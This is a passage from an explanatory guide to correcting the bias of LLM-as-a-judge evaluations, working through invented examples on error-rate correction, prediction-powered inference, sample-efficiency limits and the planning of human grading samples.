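The tool also creates risks. An expert who rewords a question until the judge finds the right passages may drop important points that the judge can't recognise. An expert who adjusts the weights after seeing the ranking can unintentionally produce the ranking she expected. Setting the weights on some answers and reporting results on others would reduce this second risk. A checklist can also miss a dangerous mistake that nobody thought to list, so people should still read some answers in full.

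Writing criteria down is useful in any case. Participants in Jisc's pilots found that the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when teachers spelled out their expectations at the start, though FE News gives no figures for this either.

### Skipping what the judge finds faultless

Graders' work falls most when they don't have to read some answers at all. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, the model found no errors in 23.8% of segments, and translators added none to 88% of these. The researchers tried giving every segment in which the model found no errors a score of 100, and separately tried leaving out texts for which it found no errors in most systems' translations. Each method swapped only one pair of systems in the ranking and reduced the number of human annotations needed by almost a quarter.

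In the other 12% of these segments, translators added errors, and in about a third of those they added at least two. The true share of missed errors may be higher, because the translators knew that the model had flagged no errors, and automation bias could have led them to miss the same ones. Measuring the risk properly would require people to grade these segments without seeing the model's output.

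Skipping the answers a judge passes suits a judge that flags too many errors, like the one in the translation study. The invented judge passes too many answers. If experts graded only the 180 answers it fails, the company would pay about $4,600, but all 60 wrong passes would remain. With the experts' own mistakes added, the company would have 74 wrong verdicts and report a pass rate of 72%, even further from the truth than the judge's own 70%.

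The company could instead have experts skip the 180 answers that the judge fails, since this judge never fails a good one. Experts would then grade the other 420 for about $10,600 and leave about 34 wrong verdicts, fewer than if one expert graded all 600. An evaluator should therefore skip expert grading only for the type of verdict, pass or fail, that the judge has proved reliable at giving. Proving this takes more evidence than a short test provides. In a test on 100 answers, this judge would fail about 30, and even if all 30 fails were correct, up to about 10% of its fails could still be wrong in the long run.

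Experts should also keep grading a random sample of the skipped answers, mixed in with the others so that the experts don't know the judge's verdict. At a 10% sampling rate, the 18 extra grades would cost $450. They would be enough to detect a large change in the judge's behaviour but not a small one, and could help correct the reported pass rate.

The same choice arises for whole systems. In 2025, WMT had too many entries for people to grade, so it used automatic metrics, including model judges, to choose which ones people would see. A system that the metrics underrated could therefore miss out on human grading. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every entry except perhaps obviously bad ones, and to limit the cost by adjusting how much of each system's work they graded. Zouhar and Kocmi's tool can do something similar by giving annotators more translations from the systems that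 people have rated highest so far, and occasional ones from the rest. The weaker systems' scores remain imprecise, but the tool allocates effort based on people's grades rather than a judge's.

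## Having the judge score everything and people grade a sample

An evaluator who needs only an average, such as a pass rate, can have the judge grade every answer while experts grade a random sample. The evaluator estimates the judge's bias by comparing the two sets of grades on the sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average. The corrected average can be more precise than one based on the experts' grades alone, though the judge's grades on individual answers are no more accurate than before.

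### How far a raw average can be off

Suppose a judge correctly grades 85% of the 600 invented answers, 360 of which deserve a pass. It misgrades 90. If all 90 are wrong passes, the measured pass rate is 75%, and if all 90 are wrong fails, it is 45%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that gives the correct grade to a fraction r of answers can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction, as long as there are enough good or bad answers for all its mistakes to fall on one side. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order for two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points here. To guarantee the right order for systems 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%.

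These are worst cases. A bias that was the same for every system would not change the ranking, but the bias usually depends on how good the system is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. This judge overstates any pass rate below 75%, because a weak system produces many bad answers that the judge can wrongly pass, and understates any above it. If these error rates hold for every system, the judge keeps the systems in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them. EuroExec's judge widened the gaps, which suggests that its error rates differed between models.

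High agreement can make a false result look more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which significance tests on raw judge scores too often found differences that weren't there. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk peaked where agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error gives narrow margins of error, so even a small bias towards one system looks like a real difference. In one demonstration, the researchers use several judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters, and still get a false result that looks highly significant.

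### Rankings in reverse

A judge that grades by comparing answers with its own can rank better systems below worse ones. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and two models also get those 80 right. Of the other 20, the first model gets 5 right and the second gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But the first model shares 15 of the judge's wrong answers and the second shares 5, so the judge scores them 95 and 85.

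Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal is complete when the questions have two possible answers and every system correctly answers every question the judge gets right. Real systems don't meet the second condition exactly. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which that model scored 79%, the order of the ten best models was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

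*Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) reports a newer experiment that supports the same conclusion. Models from three families sorted emails, and a copy of the weaker model in each family then compared that model's answers with a stronger model's. The copy picked the better answer 25% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. A judge that works out the answer again tends to prefer whatever it said before, so it does worst when the other model is usually right. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and a judge with a reliable reference answer would not have this problem.

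### Correcting with the judge's error rates

One way to remove the bias starts from two rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then:

judge's pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

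Suppose the invented company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. It passes 324 of the 360 good answers and 60 of the 240 bad ones, so it passes 64% of all answers. The formula gives (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 60%, the true share of good answers. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges.

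The denominator, 0.65 here, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. A poor judge has a small J, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator.

In practice, the company has to estimate both rates from its experts' grades. Suppose it has a new batch of 600 answers, 60% of which again deserve a pass, and the experts grade a random 150 of them, with these results:

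| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 86 | 7 | 93 |
| Experts fail | 16 | 41 | 57 |
| Total | 102 | 48 | 150 |

The estimated sensitivity is 92% (86 of 93) and the estimated specificity is 72% (41 of 57), both close to the true rates. The judge passes 64% of the other 450 answers, which the formula corrects to 56%. The company would get closer to the true 60% by ignoring the judge and counting only the experts' grades, which give 62%.

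This was only partly bad luck. With this judge, the corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 8 for the experts' grades alone. The correction uses those grades only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the pass rate directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human-only grading with the same number of labels. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even with unlimited answers to grade. When both are 90%, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Casual users' votes are noisy, so some of the apparent judge error on Chatbot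 Arena may have been voter error.

The method's advantage is that the share of good answers can differ between the labelled set and the set being measured. A company could deliberately fill the labelled set with bad answers and still get an unbiased result, provided that the labelled set was large enough and the judge's error rates were the same on both sets.

### Correcting with the difference between people and judge

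Prediction-powered inference does not use the judge's error rates. The evaluator averages the judge's scores on the answers that people did not grade, then adds the mean human-minus-judge difference on the sample. In the invented sample, the experts passed 62% and the judge passed 68%, a difference of −6 points. The judge passed 64% of the rest, so the estimate is 58%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased however small the sample, as long as both groups of answers are random draws from the same source.

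The same sum can start from the experts' grades: 62% + (64% − 68%) = 58%. The judge passed more of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier, so the correction lowers the experts' figure. But some of that 4-point gap comes from the judge's own mistakes, and it is better to subtract only part of it. A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, therefore multiplies the gap by a weight, λ:

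estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

All the methods so far fit this formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error-rate correction corresponds to a λ of 1/J, which is at least 1 for any judge better than chance.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 150 grades alone | 0 | 62% | ±7.8 points |
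| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about 0.5 | 60% | ±6.4 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 58% | ±7.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | about 1.55 | 56% | ±11.2 points |

The margins assume the judge's true error rates. The invented numbers happen to put the tuned estimate at exactly 60%, but its narrower margin is not a coincidence. Evaluators should therefore use the tuned version when their human sample comes from the same answers, and keep the error-rate correction for labels from elsewhere.

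### The sample efficiency factor

The best λ also shows how much the judge contributes. Let n be the number of human-graded answers and N the number of others. Let V be the variance of the human scores, W the variance of the judge's scores, and C the covariance between them. The variance of the estimate is:

V/n − 2λC/n + λ²W(1/n + 1/N)

This is smallest when λ = C / (W(1 + n/N)). The correlation between human and judge scores, ρ, satisfies ρ² = C²/(VW), so putting the best λ back into the formula gives:

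(V/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

Human grades alone have a variance of V/n. Dividing that by the new variance gives the sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more human labels the evaluator would have needed for the same precision without a judge:

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

| Correlation ρ | Factor, n = 150 and N = 450 | 150 labels are worth | Worth if N were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
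| 0.5 | 1.23 | 185 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 237 | 294 |
| 0.9 | 2.55 | 382 | 789 |

If the judge matched the experts on every answer, ρ would be 1 and the factor would be 4, so 150 labels would be equivalent to 600. The invented judge has a ρ of about 0.66, so 150 labels are equivalent to about 224.

Correlations near 0.9 are hard to reach because experts make mistakes too. If each expert misgrades 8% of answers, as in the earlier examples, two experts' grades correlate at only about 0.70. A judge as good as a second expert would make 150 labels worth about 237. Even if a judge were always right, its grades would correlate at only about 0.83 with one expert's, making the 150 labels worth about 2.1 times as many.

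Raw agreement is a poor guide to ρ for the same reason it is a poor guide to kappa. The two experts in the earlier kappa example agreed on 86% of answers, but their grades correlated at only 0.22. A judge that matched an expert no better than that would give 150 human labels the precision of 156. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can be unbiased and still have a ρ of zero at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. Such a judge's average is right, but an evaluator would need as many human labels to confirm this as human-only grading would have needed.

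### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers judges that are no more accurate than the system they grade. If a judge's agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true pass rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2. They also prove that no other unbiased method does better than tuned prediction-powered inference under the same conditions. The evaluator therefore needs at least half as many human labels as with human-only grading, however many answers the judge grades.

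The reason is that a strong system gives few bad answers. Suppose 540 of the 600 answers deserve a pass, a true pass rate of 90%, and the judge is also right 90% of the time, so there are 60 bad answers and the judge makes 60 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it fails all 60 bad answers and its mistakes are all good answers that it fails. Even then, only half of its fails are correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8 with unlimited answers. If its 60 mistakes are all wrong passes, it passes everything and doesn't help. As the system and the judge both approach 100%, the best possible factor approaches 2.

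The ceiling is lower for the invented company, which has 150 human grades and 450 others. With ρ² = 0.5, the formula gives 1.6, so the 150 human grades would be worth at most 240.

The theorem assumes that people and the judge both give one of two grades, that the human sample is a simple random sample, and that the method uses no information about the answers except their grades. "The judge is no more accurate than the system" is a fair description of the condition only if grading an answer is about as hard as producing it.

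The condition compares the judge's agreement with the system's pass rate, so it depends on how hard the questions are. The invented system passes only 60% and its judge is right on 84% of answers, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit that covers this case. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε no greater than 1, the limit is 2/ε. Here ε is 16%/40%, or 0.4, so the limit is 5. But the actual factor for this judge is only 1.8 with unlimited answers, so a limit above 2 doesn't guarantee a large saving.

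In experiments, the factor usually stayed below 2 even where the theorem allowed more. When the leading models of 2024 were the judges on MMLU, it exceeded 2 only for Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It did not exceed 2 when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 judged the six models in Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot comparisons, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. These figures assume the judge has unlimited answers to grade, so real savings would be smaller. These judges are old, but the theorem applies equally to a new judge if the system it grades has improved as much as the judge has.

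### What the limit leaves open

A judge that is clearly stronger than the system it grades can save more human labels, which matters to a company that deploys a small, cheap model and can afford a large one as its judge. A judge can also save more labels when grading is much easier than answering, for instance because an expert has written a detailed checklist.

A judge can also give a probability instead of a pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer as the score. The factor rose in every case. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was the stronger model, and slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. They prove a similar limit for such scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

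Some methods accept a little bias in return for less random error, which puts them outside the theorem. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep both error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the human-graded sample. This prevents a handful of unusual labels from producing an implausible estimate. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, roughly the effect of 10% more labels. When they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

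### Planning the two stages

An evaluator can use the same mathematics in advance to decide how many answers people should grade. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats the evaluation as two-stage sampling, in which the judge scores all the answers first and people then grade a subset. The evaluator begins with n*, the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without a judge. If T is the total number of answers, including those people grade, the number of human grades needed is:

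n = T(1 − ρ²) / (T/n* − ρ²)

For a target of 200 human grades and a ρ² of 0.7, people need to grade 65 answers if the judge scores 2,000, and 93 if it scores 400. n never falls below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge scores. With a ρ² of 0.1 and a target of 100, doubling the number of answers the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the number of human grades needed by only three.

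Suppose the invented company wants a margin of ±5 points. Without a judge, it would need 369 expert grades. With a judge whose ρ is 0.7 scoring a total of 600 answers, it would need 270. If the company wrote more questions and the judge scored 2,000 answers, the company would need 207.

The method's weakness is that the company has to estimate ρ from a pilot. If 50 pilot answers give a correlation of 0.7, the true value could easily lie anywhere from about 0.52, which would require 323 expert grades for 600 answers, to about 0.82, which would require 206. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low value. The company can also recalculate ρ on the full sample and report the margin it achieved, which may be wider than planned.

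### Separate samples for separate systems

Reusing the judge's error rates from one system on the next would save a lot of labels, but it can easily make a comparison between the two less accurate. Suppose the invented company compares two equally good models, each with a true pass rate of 60%. The second writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 35% of its bad answers instead of 25%. Overall, the judge passes 64% of the first model's answers and 68% of the second's. If the company corrects both scores with the first model's error rates, it gets 60% and 66%. The correction divides the false 4-point gap by a J of 0.65, which widens it to about 6 points.

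Fiedler found a much more severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
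| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident result that favored the worse model. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated its lead, and the interval just missed the true value. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each system and the difference between them, and to weaken their claims when J is low or the difference is large.

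Successive versions of one system can differ enough to cause the same problem. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared judges' verdicts on 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent with the results of the software's tests. The study measures how a fixed judge's errors change, but it doesn't cover human graders because the reference grades came from tests. Judges wrongly accepted more of the failed code when it came from more capable agents. Reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. In separate data on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that didn't affect the outcome.

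A judge also saves fewer labels in a comparison than it does for one system's pass rate. Two versions tend to pass and fail on the same questions, so having people grade both versions' answers to the same question already removes much of the noise. If r is the correlation between the two versions' true results and rₑ the correlation between the judge's errors on them, Li shows that:

factor for the comparison − 1 = (factor for one system − 1) × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ)

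This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions and that the versions' results vary equally. With a factor of 1.8 for one system, an r of 0.6 and unrelated errors, the factor for the comparison is only 1.32. In Li's data, adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by 5%, about as much as grading nine more tasks would have.

### When nobody can identify the bias

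Without any human grades, an evaluator can't calculate a judge's bias from its verdicts. A reported pass rate of 64% could equally come from a true rate of 64% and a perfect judge, a true rate of 60% and a judge with the error rates above, or a true rate of 80% and a judge that fails a fifth of the good answers.

More data from the judge doesn't help, even with an apparently sophisticated statistical model. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a common model for removing a judge's preference for long answers from pairwise comparisons. The model gives each answer a quality score plus a bonus for length, and the difference between two answers' totals determines the probability that the judge prefers one of them. But if every long answer's quality goes up by one unit and the bonus for length goes down by one unit, the totals and predictions stay the same,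 so no number of comparisons can separate quality from the bonus. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where 26 times as many comparisons provided no further information about the bonus.

Software that fits this model still prints a "debiased" score, because the model treats length and quality as unrelated. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but when better answers really are longer, it takes some of their quality out of the score. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. By contrast, swapping the order of the answers reveals a preference for whichever comes first.

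The same idea can reveal a preference for length. The evaluator prepares a short and a long version of the same content and has the judge compare both with other answers. Any consistent difference must come from the presentation. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate version in every pair with equal content. This method needs no human grades, but it measures only the biases the evaluator thought of. It may also be difficult to lengthen an expert answer without changing its quality.

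A more general solution is to have people grade a small set of answers and apply the length correction only if it brings the judge closer to their grades. With ten or more graded answers, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions. Xu and colleagues claim only that its error rate is below 6%, presumably because many of the decisions reused the same data. The correction greatly helped five cheap judges of the fifteen they tested and did nothing for the strongest, so a leading model used as a judge may have no length bias to remove.

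### Choosing the human sample

The evaluator has to choose the answers for human grading at random, or at least know each answer's chance of selection. If experts grade whichever answers are quickest to read, the judge's bias on those answers may differ from its bias on the rest, and no formula can correct for that difference. The experts also need to grade without seeing the judge's output.

Some answers can be more likely than others to be chosen for human grading. Suppose the company's experts grade half of the answers that the judge fails and a quarter of those that it passes. Each grade in the first group then stands for two answers, and each in the second for four. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows that, with these weights, the result remains valid however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes it less precise.

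Having people grade more answers where the judge is less reliable reduces the number of human grades needed, though often not by much. The paper's example has two groups of 500 answers, with ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target precision equal to that of 200 human grades. The plan that needs the fewest human grades takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, a plain random sample would need about 101. The saving from using groups reached 12.9% when the ρ² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. Separate sampling rates are therefore worthwhile only if a pilot shows a large difference in the judge's reliability between groups, such as a judge that does well on tax questions and badly on contracts.

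An evaluator who uses the error-rate correction also has to balance the good and bad answers in the sample people grade. If 90% of answers deserve a pass, a random sample of 150 contains about 15 bad ones, far too few to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. This works best with answers whose correct grades are already known, because otherwise an expert has to read answers to find the bad ones.

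### When to go back to human-only grading

Arawjo offers a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. If people grade 150 items and only the judge scores another 450, the 150 human labels are worth 214 at a ρ² of 0.4 and 176 at 0.2. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels. That is only the minimum for running the method, and 15 labels would still leave a very wide margin of error.

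Even with a good enough ρ, a judge may not be worth setting up if the company wants high precision from a fixed set of answers. For a margin of ±4 points, a judge with a ρ of 0.7 would save only 21 expert grades, reducing the number needed from 576 to 555. For ±5 points, it would save about 100 grades, worth $2,500, which doesn't cover the $4,000 set-up cost for a single run. Over five runs, the grades saved would be worth about $12,500, but only if experts grade a new sample each time.

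People should also grade everything when each answer needs its own correct verdict. When two versions are so close that the judge's bias could easily exceed the difference between them, it is usually better to pay experts to grade both versions' answers to more questions.

The company doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the judge before the experts start. If the 150 answers are a simple random sample, the average of the experts' grades is a valid human-only result even if the judge turns out to be poor. The company can then report 62%, plus or minus 8 points, and has wasted only the cost of the judge.
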